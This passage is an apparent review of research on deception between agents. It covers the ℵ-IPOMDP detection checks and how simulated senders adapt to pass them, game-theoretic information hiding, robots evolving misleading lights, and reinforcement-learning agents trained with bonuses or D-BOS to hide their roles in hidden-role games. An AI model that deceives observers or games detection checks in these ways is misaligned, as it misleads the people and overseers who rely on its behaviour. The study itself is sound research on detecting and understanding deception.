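Alon and colleagues propose a defence for a receiver that cannot model its deceiver. They call it the ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), and it extends the interactive POMDP. They compare it to an ant colony infiltrated by a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards may not see through the disguise, but they can notice that the newcomer eats instead of working. Similarly, the receiver can notice that no sender it can model would behave this way, even if it doesn't understand the trick.

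The first check is whether the sender's actions are typical of each type on the list. If a type's choices do not depend on earlier rounds, the receiver can compare how often each action has occurred, F̂(a), with how often it should occur, F(a). The type passes if, for every action,

|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ F(a)

where δ sets how much deviation the receiver tolerates.

Threshold senders react to earlier rounds, so this test does not work for them. Instead, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. It then compresses the actual offers and checks whether their compression ratio falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. A long run of identical offers fails the check for a random sender because it compresses too well.

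The second check compares the receiver's total reward with what it should have earned from each type of sender. The receiver again simulates many games, and a type passes if the receiver's total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles for that type. Suppose ω is 0.1, the receiver accepts everything, and the sender offers 0.4 and then 0.1 in every later round. After two rounds the receiver has 0.5. The 10th percentile for a random sender is 0.4, so the sender passes as random. After three rounds the receiver has 0.6, but the 10th percentile has risen to 0.8, so the sender fails.

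The receiver combines the checks for each type with the rule

f(t) = f(t − 1) AND typical(t) AND reward(t)

A type therefore stays on the list only if it has passed both checks in every round so far. Once no types are left, the receiver abandons its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is the "grim trigger", rejecting every offer until the end. In a game of pure conflict, it is minimax, choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff.

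Rejecting everything leaves the receiver with nothing, so the policy works best as a threat. The ToM(1) sender can simulate the receiver, including its checks, so it can predict what will trigger them.

### What the protection achieves and what it costs

With the checks in place, ToM(1) senders still pose as random, but they have to vary their offers to pass the first check and give away more to pass the second. In the 2024 version of the paper, Alon and colleagues report that the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40% with δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3. The senders eventually set off the checks by repeating offers too often.

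A sender with s = 0.5 has little room to adapt, because a random sender gives away half of the money on average, and imitating one would leave this sender with a payoff of zero. It takes part only when the checks are lenient. A sender with s = 0.1 can imitate a random sender more closely, and it continues until the offers it would have to make are no longer worthwhile. It still gains from deception, but less.

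Alon and colleagues tested five values of δ with five values of ω, running each combination 50 times according to the text but 20 times according to a figure caption. Under the paper's formulas, higher values make the compression and reward checks stricter, although the paper sometimes describes ω the other way round. Against ToM(1) senders, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round, and some settings cut its reward by more than half compared with no checks. A narrower income gap therefore does not always leave the receiver better off, because constant rejection leaves both agents with nothing.

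Strict settings also caused false alarms against honest random senders. With ω = 0.1, an honest random sender's total has about a 15% to 20% chance of falling outside the permitted range in any given round. Exclusion is permanent, so the risk over 12 rounds is higher. Once the receiver starts rejecting everything, it gives up an average of 0.5 per round, and a random sender does not change its behaviour in response.

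No combination worked best against every sender. The receiver can limit false alarms by simulating the types on its list, but it cannot simulate the deceiver, so it cannot estimate how many deceivers it will miss.

The checks can also flag differences unrelated to deception. The receiver may have the wrong prior, or the sender may make an honest mistake or be simpler than any type on the list. An unusually generous sender can also fail the reward check, because the check has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence.

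### A test in a game of pure conflict

The second test is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One of two payoff matrices is chosen at random and used for 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player may know which matrix is in use, but the column player is never told and has to infer it from the row player's choices. Neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

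| Matrix and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows that the true matrix is 1. A ToM(−1) row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it expects to earn 2 on average from the top row and 2/3 from the bottom, and it plays top. In matrix 2 the same reasoning would lead it to play bottom, so a ToM(0) column player can infer matrix 1 from a top choice. The column player then picks the middle column, and both players earn 0.

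A ToM(1) row player starts by playing bottom to suggest matrix 2. The ToM(0) column player responds with the left column, which would be safe in matrix 2 but loses 4 in matrix 1. Because the column player cannot see its losses, it cannot use them to correct its mistake. Alon and colleagues report an average gap of 7 points between the two players.

A ToM(2) column player expects this bluff. It interprets bottom as a sign of matrix 1 and picks the right column, so it gains 2 and the row player loses 2. The row player has no model of a column player that sees through the bluff, so it treats the unexpected choices as noise and keeps bluffing.

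The ℵ-IPOMDP protects the row player, a would-be deceiver, from its more sophisticated opponent by making it play honestly. With payoffs hidden, the row player can only check whether its opponent's behaviour is typical. Repeatedly choosing right fails this check, because a ToM(0) column player would hardly ever do it. The row player then switches to minimax. In matrix 1, the worst it can earn is 0 from the top row and −2 from the bottom, so it plays top, as the naive row player would. The ToM(2) column player then does best by choosing the middle column, and both earn 0.

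## Where does the incentive to mislead come from if nobody wrote it into the agent?

The agents in the fruit shop and the ultimatum game mislead each other although nobody rewards them for it. Alon and colleagues write that they "only rely on theory of mind and planning" for this result. But an agent plans within a game, and the game may supply much of the incentive. The argument for the fruit buyer has five steps:

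1. The buyer's objective contains only the value of the fruit, the length of the walk and the price.
2. The seller watches the first choice before it sets prices, and it charges more for oranges if it thinks the buyer loves them.
3. The buyer can predict these prices.
4. The buyer cares about what it will pay later as well as what it gains now.
5. For some buyers, the discount is worth more than the fruit they give up in the first stage.

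These buyers therefore start with the fruit they like less. The reasoning is sound, but the buyer uses theory of mind only to predict the prices. The incentive to mislead comes from the game, not from the buyer's objective. The researchers designed the game so that the seller moves after watching the buyer, and so that a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. They acknowledge that deception needs these conflicting payoffs as well as theory of mind.

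### Changing one ingredient at a time

The orange lover from the earlier example shows what each ingredient contributes. This buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The apple is at a distance of 1 and the orange at a distance of 9, and nobody's choices are noisy. The last column shows how much information the first choice reveals across buyers with all possible tastes.

| Change to the game | First choice | Buyer's total | Information revealed |
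|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apple | 4.25 | 0 bits |
| The buyer has no model of the seller | Orange | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| The buyer ignores later payoffs | Orange | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| The seller understands the buyer's strategy | Apple | 4.00 | 0 bits |
| A friend replaces the seller | Orange | 10.00 | 0.88 bits |

The friend's payoff doesn't conflict with the buyer's. The friend watches the buyer's first choice, then brings a second piece of fruit for free and earns whatever that fruit is worth to the buyer. A naive friend brings whichever fruit the buyer took first, an apple or an orange.

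Here, planning ahead makes the buyer more open about its taste. Take a buyer that values the apple at 2 and the orange at 8. If it considers only the first stage, it picks the apple, because the apple gains it 1 and the long walk to the orange would lose it 1. But the friend then brings a second fruit of the same kind, which raises the total to 7 for the orange and 3 for the apple. The buyer therefore walks the extra distance to make its taste clear. Every buyer that values the apple at less than 3 does the same. If buyers ignored the friend, only those that value the apple at less than 1 would take the orange. A buyer with a large enough hand-crafted penalty on revealed information would hide its taste even here.

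The friend can also hold a false belief without doing any harm, and that alone does not create a conflict between its payoff and the buyer's. When a buyer walks 9 steps, the friend concludes that the buyer must value the orange at 9 or more. This is false for two-thirds of these buyers, but the friend still brings all of them the fruit they prefer.

Without a model of its opponent, the buyer no longer responds to the conflict between them, though the conflict remains. Some evidence from animals and children fits this. Alon and colleagues cite studies in which corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, used ruses to protect their hidden food when another bird was watching, but only if they had stolen food themselves. All the birds presumably want to keep their food, so the difference probably lies in what they expect an onlooker to do. Alon and colleagues also cite an experiment by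 Ding and others in which honest young children began to lie after training in theory of mind.

Whether the buyer hides its taste depends on how much it values future gains. Suppose it values each unit gained in the last stage at δ units now. An orange lover that takes the apple loses 1 immediately and gains 4.25 later, so it hides its taste only if δ is above about 0.24. A buyer that values the apple at nothing loses 2 immediately, so it needs a δ of at least 0.47 to do the same. At δ = 0, the buyer has no reason to hide anything, even if it can predict the seller perfectly. A designer could therefore make this buyer honest by making it short-sighted, but it would then also fail at any task that requires looking ahead.

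The orange lover loses only 0.25 when the seller's error is corrected, but the keen house buyers lost their whole gain. Whether hiding still helps against an opponent with a correct model depends on the game, and economists have studied that question since the 1960s.

### Ignoring what you know

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of such games in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents one of their examples. The game is in state A or state B with equal probability, and only one of the two players knows which. In state A, the informed player scores 1 if it plays top and its opponent plays left. In state B, it scores 1 if it plays bottom and its opponent plays right. Otherwise it scores 0, and the opponent loses whatever the informed player scores. The state never changes, and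 both players see each other's moves.

In a single round, the informed player should play top in state A and bottom in state B. The opponent can only guess, so the informed player scores 1/2 on average. But this move reveals the state, so in later rounds the opponent plays right in state A and left in state B, and the informed player scores nothing.

The informed player can instead choose its move by tossing a coin in every round, whatever the state. If the opponent plays left, the informed player scores when the state is A and the coin lands on top, which happens a quarter of the time. The result is the same if the opponent plays right. Ignoring its information therefore earns the informed player 1/4 on average in every round. A third option is to toss the coin until the final round and use the information then.

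| Average score per round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the information at once | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Never use it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Use it only in the last round | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.253 |

The opponent knows that the informed player is tossing a coin, and correctly concludes that the moves carry no information.

Aumann and Maschler's general result says when this is worthwhile. Let p be the opponent's probability for state A, and let u(p) be what the informed player earns per round if it ignores its information. In this game, u(p) = p(1 − p). By letting its first move depend on the state, the informed player can split p into several possible beliefs pₛ, each arising with probability λₛ. An opponent that knows the strategy updates correctly, so these beliefs must average to the original one:

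Σ λₛ pₛ = p

In a long game, the informed player earns the highest value of Σ λₛ u(pₛ) that it can reach under this constraint. If it reveals nothing, the belief stays at 1/2 and the player earns 1/4 per round. Splitting the belief into 1/4 and 3/4 would earn it only 3/16 per round, and splitting it into 0 and 1 would earn nothing, so the player reveals nothing.

Opposed payoffs create a reason to hide information only if the other player can use it. Suppose the informed player loses 1 where it previously scored 1. It now has a safe row in each state, bottom in A and top in B. Playing the safe row reveals the state, but the opponent can't use that knowledge, so the informed player loses nothing. If it ignored its information, it would lose 1/4 per round. Full disclosure is therefore best, even though the two players are still complete opponents.

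### Bluffing against correct odds

Alon and colleagues tested their ℵ-IPOMDP in another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, the game with two payoff matrices. If the row player reveals which matrix is in use, the opponent can hold its payoff to 0. If the row player ignores this information, the opponent plays right and again holds its payoff to 0. The row player's best strategy is to reveal the matrix only partially. In matrix 1, it picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4, and in matrix 2 it reverses these probabilities. It then repeats the row it picked for the rest of the game.

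An opponent that knows this strategy and sees the row player choose top will think matrix 1 has a 75% probability. Top then earns an average of 3 against left and 1 against middle or right, so the row player averages at least 1 per round whatever the opponent chooses. With Alon and colleagues' safeguard, the ToM(1) row player got only 0.

In one game out of four, the row player's choice points to the wrong matrix and lowers the opponent's belief in the true one from 50% to 25%. The signal is misleading in these games even though the opponent has a perfect model of the row player's strategy. If the opponent answers top with middle and bottom with left, the row player earns all its points in these games, 4 per round. The opponent still benefits from paying attention to the signal, because it raises the opponent's belief in the true matrix to 62.5% on average.

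Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker from 1950, works in a similar way. Two players each put 1 in the pot and get one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player can bet 1 or check, which means declining to bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can either fold or add 1 to the pot to call, in which case the higher card wins.

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) sets out the equilibrium. After a check, the second player always bets with a 3 and bets with a 1 one time in three. Suppose the first player holds the 2 and faces such a bet. The probability of a bluff is

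(1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

A call risks 1 to win the 3 already in the pot, and it breaks even given how often the opponent bluffs. The first player therefore cannot do better by calling more or less often, even though it knows how often the opponent bluffs.

The bluffs nevertheless improve the second player's results. In equilibrium, the second player wins an average of 1/18 per hand. If it never bluffed, the first player could safely fold a 2 whenever the second player bet, and the second player would lose an average of 1/18 per hand against the best reply. Bluffing helps here because it makes strong and weak hands look partly alike.

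People find complete concealment difficult. In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had participants play three kinds of Aumann–Maschler game over one to five rounds. Participants used their information very accurately when revealing it was the best strategy, but they could not fully ignore it when they should have. Still, informed players did not earn less than they would have without the information, and they revealed less when revealing was more harmful.

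### Customers who refuse a good offer

Real sellers also face buyers who can hold back. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) models a shop that recognises returning customers. In an example using their formulas, each customer visits twice. Half value the product at $100 per visit and the other half at $60, and it costs the shop nothing to supply. A fixed price of $100 brings in an average of $100 per customer over the two visits, and a fixed price of $60 brings in $120.

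The shop could instead ask $100 on the first visit, then $100 again from anyone who bought and $60 from anyone who refused. If customers think only about the current visit, the shop earns $130 on average. But a high-value customer who looks ahead can refuse the first offer, buy at $60 on the second visit and gain $40. To get this customer to buy on both visits, the shop must let the customer gain the same $40, so it can collect at most $160 for the two purchases. Its average revenue falls to $110.

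In this model, this is always exactly halfway between what the two fixed prices earn, so one of them earns at least as much. Acquisti and Varian conclude that a shop facing such customers should not use purchase history. In the example, it charges everyone $60. No customer hides anything, because the possibility of hiding was enough to change the shop's policy. Tracking becomes profitable again if more than six in seven customers are short-sighted. It can also be profitable if the shop uses what it learns to offer better service to people who value it highly.

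The shop in this model can promise its future prices. Taylor (2004) drops that assumption in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*. In his model, one firm sells a product and may then sell its customer list to a second firm, which offers a different product. Customers who value one product highly are more likely to value the other highly.

Suppose each product is worth either $100 or $30 to a customer. For half of the customers, each product has a 90% chance of being worth $100, and for the rest the chance is 10%. The first firm asks $100. If customers don't expect it to sell the list, those who buy have an 82% chance of valuing the second product at $100, and those who refuse have an 18% chance. The second firm asks the buyers for $100 and the others for $30. It earns an average of $56 per customer with the list and would earn $50 without it, so the list is worth $6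 per customer.

If customers expect the sale, about 21% of those who value both products at $100 refuse the first offer in equilibrium, to look like low-value customers. The chance that someone who refused values the second product at $100 is now exactly 30%, so the second firm earns the same from this group whether it asks $100 or $30. The second firm's beliefs are correct throughout. The list is worth nothing, although it still contains 0.17 bits of information about how much a customer values the second product, compared with 0.32 bits when customers are naive.

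The customers gain nothing in this case, because the second firm asks everyone for $100. The first firm loses sales. If the low value were $40 instead of $30, the first firm would do better to charge everyone $40 and avoid the refusals, and customers with the high value would gain $60 each.

Longer relationships can strengthen the effect. Taylor describes the result of *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) as rather stark. A seller that deals repeatedly with the same buyer and cannot commit to future prices generally has to keep its price low and learns nothing about the buyer until near the end of the relationship.

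Hiding can also help the seller. In the model in *Hide and seek* (Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, 2012), all customers choose to stay anonymous when anonymity is free, and the monopolist then makes its highest profit. Each customer has an incentive to hide, but customers as a group may be better off if hiding is somewhat costly.

A similar division of gains appears in path planning. In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker travels to one of two places while a defender, who knows the attacker's strategy, decides which place to reinforce. Suppose, for illustration, that both places are 10 km from the start, the first 4 km of the route are the same, and the defender adds one unit of defence per kilometre travelled. If one place is the target 60% of the time, the defender reinforces it until the routes divide. An attacker going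 there faces 10 units, as many as if the defender had known its target from the start. An attacker going to the other place faces only 6. So only the attacker with the less likely target benefits, even though the defender has made the best possible use of what it saw.

### Gains that need a mistaken opponent

Other gains disappear once the opponent has the right model. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, describe a simplified football game in which one player can move two squares at once and its opponent doesn't know this. The player has to decide when to start playing in a way that may reveal the ability. Shi and colleagues define the value of this deception as the player's payoff minus what it would get if the opponent knew about the move, so the value is zero by definition when the opponent's model is correct.

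Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) examines how many mistaken receivers a liar needs. In a simplified version, an attacker names Calais or Normandy as its target, then attacks one of them and succeeds if the defender has guarded the other. Some defenders believe every announcement, and the rest work out the attacker's strategy.

If 70% of defenders believe the announcement, the attacker should always lie, which succeeds against every believer and fails against everyone else. If only 30% believe it, always lying would succeed just 30% of the time. The attacker does better to attack the announced place half of the time, which gives it a 50% chance against any defender. The announcement then gives no information about where the attack will come, and even the believers guard the right place half of the time. Crawford's model also has equilibria of this second kind, in which having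 enough rational players protects the naive ones.

The believers in this example are wrong in an obvious way, but a receiver with accurate statistics can also make systematic mistakes. Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010) studies receivers who know how a sender behaves on average across a group of situations but not how its behaviour varies between them. For example, a shop assistant might give honest advice about nine cheap products and lie about one expensive product. A customer who knows that the assistant is honest nine times in ten, and applies that figure to every product, will trust the assistant too much about the expensive one. More data of the same kind would only confirm the average. The ToM(0) seller, by contrast, would get the averages wrong too.

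Exploiting an opponent's mistakes can earn far more than equilibrium bluffing. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program that uses an opponent's previous hands to find weaknesses. In Kuhn poker against opponents with deliberately flawed strategies, it earned about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand, while a program that learned only by playing versions of itself earned about 0.03. The flaws included too much aggression and too much caution, so not all of the gain came from misleading opponents.

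Aumann and Maschler's equation for beliefs can distinguish effects that require a mistaken receiver from those that don't. If a receiver has a correct model, its beliefs after the signals average to its belief before them. The ToM(0) house seller breaks this rule when all buyers leave early, because every visit then lowers its belief that the buyer is keen. Only a mistaken receiver can be moved repeatedly in the same wrong direction, or lose to a lie that carries no penalty in a game of pure conflict. A sender can withhold information, bluff some of the time and get a lower price as a result even when the receiver's model is correct.

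### Is reward enough?

Alon and colleagues follow the approach of *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, designers don't need a separate objective for each ability. Silver and colleagues add that a reward-maximising agent may do better than an equilibrium strategy because it can take advantage of other agents' mistakes.

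The fruit buyer example supports part of this. The buyer hides its taste when doing so increases its reward and would reveal it to a friend, though its objective has no term for hiding or revealing. The example also fits the point about mistakes, since the buyer earns an extra 0.25 from a seller that misreads it.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number cannot adequately represent everything an intelligent agent has to balance, and that agents built this way carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They favour objectives that keep several goals separate. The fruit game illustrates this risk because nothing in the buyer's reward penalises misleading the seller. A designer who wanted an honest buyer would have to include honesty in the objective, restrict what the buyer may do, or change the game so that hiding information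 no longer increases the buyer's reward.

This evidence also leaves part of the thesis untested. Silver and colleagues expect an agent to acquire its abilities by learning to maximise reward, but Alon and colleagues gave their ToM(1) buyer a finished model of the seller. The simulation shows that an agent with such a model can deceive without being rewarded for deception, but not that maximising reward would have produced the model.

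## Do agents that learn by trial and error come to mislead?

Unlike the fruit buyer, agents that learn by trial and error don't start with a model of their opponent, but some still come to mislead others. One example is a population of simulated robots whose controllers only linked their sensors to their tracks and a lamp.

### Robots that compete for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten robots in a three-by-three-metre arena. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the other robots could see. The light used no energy, but it could attract competitors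 to the food, where only eight robots fitted at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Thirty numbers, random at first, set how strongly each sensor reading affected a robot's tracks and light. After ten trials, the researchers selected the most successful fifth of the population, then recombined and mutated their numbers to make the next generation. They ran this for 500 generations and repeated each version of the experiment with 20 separate populations. The score counted only food and poison, so these were reward-maximising agents, although the trial and error happened over generations and not within a robot's lifetime.

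The researchers then varied how much the robots' interests conflicted. In one version, the ten robots in a colony were identical, and whole colonies survived or died out according to their average score, so a robot that attracted others to the food helped its own copies. In 12 populations, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. These robots collected more points than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled.

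In another version, the robots in a colony were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, so one robot gained when another went to the wrong place. In all 20 populations, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, they were still attracted to blue light, and these colonies scored worse than colonies without lights. The robots, arena and scoring were the same in both versions, so the conflict between the robots' payoffs explains why one version produced useful signals and the other misleading ones.

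Robots kept approaching a light even though others used it against them. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots lit up at random. Once robots had evolved to stay at the food, most of the light came from there, so approaching light became a good way to find food. Other robots could then exploit this attraction, much as predatory fireflies exploit the flashes of real mates.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

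Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation with unrelated robots and individual selection. In one experiment, they forced the robots to emit blue light at random half of the time. The light soon became more intense near the food, and it reliably attracted robots after generation 9. In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve.

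To measure what the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. They then counted how often the food lay in each. If p is the resulting distribution, the information index is

I = (H_max − H(p)) / H_max

where H_max is the entropy of four equally likely quarters. The index is 0 if the light says nothing about where the food is, and 1 if it always gives the direction away.

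When the robots' use of the light could evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, which is 0.24 bits out of a possible 2. The food then became crowded, and robots that lit up there did worse than robots that stayed dark. Over the next 30 generations the index fell steeply, although nobody had rewarded the robots for giving less information. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

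The index never reached zero, however. Mitri and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop:

1. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely.
2. A robot that lights up at the food then attracts a crowd and loses points, so selection favours robots that stay dark.
3. As more robots stay dark, blue light becomes a poorer guide, and robots respond to it less.
4. Lighting up at the food now attracts few competitors, so there is little pressure to remove what remains, and mutation keeps reintroducing it.

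The robots' positions also reveal where the food is. Suppose eight robots sit at the food while two wander around, and all ten light up half the time. On average, four lights shine at the food and one elsewhere. If the feeding robots cut their rate to one time in eight, close to the rate that evolved, one light shines at the food and one elsewhere. But the food takes up about 2% of the arena, so blue light is still far more concentrated there than anywhere else.

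The evidence for the feedback loop is suggestive. The pressure to stay dark was stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further test, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth halfway through. Robots lit up at the food a third less often, yet the information did not fall, because more of them were at the food.

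Weak selection also allowed the robots' behaviour to vary. In the last ten generations, 62% of robots never lit up at the food, while 11% lit up there more than half of the time. About a third avoided blue light altogether.

These robots had no model of each other and did not plan. Selection linked their lights to other robots' behaviour over hundreds of generations, so misleading signals can develop without an explicit theory of mind. The robots' problem was easy, though, because each only had to switch a lamp on or off in the right place.

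### A bonus for misleading in Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) sets a much harder problem. In its game, Rescue the General, six soldiers move around a map and see only a few tiles in each direction. Four blue soldiers know which way the general is and win by dragging him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier wins by finding and killing him. One green soldier earns a point for each tree it cuts down, whatever happens to the general. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so blue soldiers have to judge whom to trust by watching how the others move and shoot.

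Red and blue each score 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. If time runs out, red scores 5 and blue scores −5. These scores seem to give red a strong incentive to pass as blue or green.

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group, all agents learned from the game's rewards alone. In the other, red also earned a bonus for misleading the others about its role. The bonus depends on the Bayes factor, the number by which an observer multiplies its belief in the agent's true role after seeing an action a:

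ρ = π*(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z)

Here π*(a) is how often agents with the true role take action a, π_z(a) is how often agents with role z take it, and P(z) is the probability the observer gives to role z. The bonus is −log ρ, so red gains when the observer's belief in the truth falls.

For example, a blue soldier knows that its five companions are one red, one green and three blue, so it initially gives each a 20% chance of being red. Suppose red soldiers take a certain action 60% of the time in the current situation, and the others take it 10% of the time. The average rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 3. If the red soldier takes that action, the blue soldier's belief that it is red rises to 60%, and the red soldier's bonus is −log 3, or −1.1. If the red soldier instead takes an action that green soldiers take 60% of the time and the others 10%, ρ is 0.5, the belief falls to 10%, and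 the bonus is +0.7.

How much an action reveals also depends on what the observer knows. Shooting at the general is more incriminating if a nearby blue soldier knows the general is there than if blue has not seen him. Each agent therefore learned to predict how others expected it to act in each role, and the training procedure calculated ρ from these predictions. Only red received the bonus, which the researchers scaled to about a quarter of red's reward so that red would still have an incentive to win.

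If the observer knows how each role really behaves, the bonus takes the same form on average as the penalty on information that Strouse and colleagues used. Red's highest possible average bonus against such an observer is zero, which it gets by acting exactly as the average soldier would. Red can average more than zero only if the observer has a wrong model of it, so the bonus rewards hiding when the observer is well informed and misleading when the observer is mistaken.

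### What the agents learned with and without the bonus

With the bonus, red became harder to identify. At the end of training, blue soldiers gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 in the group without the bonus. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue soldier would score 0.659 by ignoring everything it saw and relying on a head count of the teams, which would mean that blue did worse with the bonus than with no information. However, the margins of error are wide, at 0.08 and 0.07, and both ranges include 0.659. The benchmark is also uncertain. For a full game with four blue soldiers, one red and one green, the type of average they use gives about 0.45, well below blue's score in both groups. The claim that blue did worse than with no information depends on this benchmark, but the gap between the groups doesn't.

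Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. If no games ran out of time, this would mean that red won about 14% of games instead of 6%. The improvement appeared only at the end of training, and blue still learned to win most games, though more slowly.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues offer two explanations: deception may be less useful in this game than they expected, or an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to find. The scores support the second explanation. When red agents from both groups were tested against the same mix of opponents, those trained with the bonus did better, so agents that learned from reward alone had failed to find a higher-scoring strategy. They may have failed because a red soldier that imitates blue badly wastes time and is still caught. The bonus rewards small steps towards deception before they help red win.

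Green, which received no bonus, started out honest but became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues measured deception by recording the bonus each player would have earned. They suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers, and that green then had to look like something else to survive. This explanation fits the group with the bonus better, because red didn't learn to deceive in the group without it. Green and blue have no conflict in the scoring, so if the explanation is right, blue's reaction to red created the conflict that gave green an incentive to deceive.

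Blue soldiers learned to act honestly in both groups, because they had to recognise each other to move the general.

### Letting the task reward set the direction

Aitchison and colleagues' bonus always pushes in the same direction, even when an agent would do better to reveal its role. The method that Sane and colleagues call Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping, or D-BOS, leaves the direction to the task reward. It works as follows:

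1. The agent keeps an estimate of each observer's belief about its role. After every action it updates this estimate with Bayes' rule, using how likely each role was to take that action.
2. A neural network called the belief critic learns to predict the agent's future task reward from what it sees and what the observers believe.
3. The method calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would change the observers' beliefs k steps later, and how that would change the critic's prediction.
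4. It adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the predicted reward.

Step 3 is possible because Bayesian updating is a smooth function. If b(z) is the observer's belief in role z after the update, and ℓ(z) is the logarithm of how often role z takes the observed action, then

∂b(z) / ∂ℓ(z) = b(z) (1 − b(z))

Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is a spy, and the trained critic estimates the agent's expected reward as 4 − 6b, where b is that belief. If spies took the observed action slightly more often, raising ℓ by 0.1, b would rise by about 0.1 × b(1 − b) = 0.025, and the expected reward would fall by 0.15. D-BOS therefore makes spies less likely to take that action. If the observer were an ally, the expected reward might instead be 2 + 3b. The same change would then raise it by 0.075, so D-BOS would make the action more likely. Once an observer is 99% sure,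 b(1 − b) is about 0.01, so the same change in ℓ would move b by only about 0.001.

Looking further ahead helps only if the agent estimates observers' beliefs accurately, and its errors can accumulate. If it misjudges the logarithms by at most ε at each step, its estimate of an observer's beliefs can be off by up to 2kε after k steps, summed over all roles. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 after one step and 0.5 after five, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement.

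Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with Aitchison and colleagues' bonus and with agents trained on the task reward alone using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They used three games, including a five-player version of *Avalon* in which two spies try to sabotage missions without being recognised by the other three players. In another, the coin game, a player competes with three others for coins and has a hidden role, selfish or altruistic, that is redrawn each episode. The table shows the results for the agent that hides its role, with standard errors.

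| Method | Rescue the General, wins | *Avalon*, wins | Coin game, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| PPO with the bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 18.5% ± 7.3 | 36.3% ± 11.0 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 6.6% ± 1.6 | 41.3% ± 3.9 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
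| D-BOS, 1 step, separate view of each observer | – | 55.7% ± 4.8 | – |

The strongest result, in the last row, comes from three *Avalon* runs in which the agent learned to estimate what each observer could see. Its win rates were 49%, 53% and 65%, compared with 29%, 34% and 40% for plain PPO. In most runs, the agent instead used its own view of the game as a stand-in for everyone else's. The evidence from the other games is much weaker. In Rescue the General, the best version of D-BOS won twice as often as PPO, but the difference is smaller than its standard error. In the coin game, most versions did no better than PPO.

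The agents also trained alongside the opponents they later faced. A spy might have learned to exploit those opponents' habits, and Sane and colleagues acknowledge that its tactics may not work on others. Win rates alone don't show whether the observers' beliefs became less accurate.

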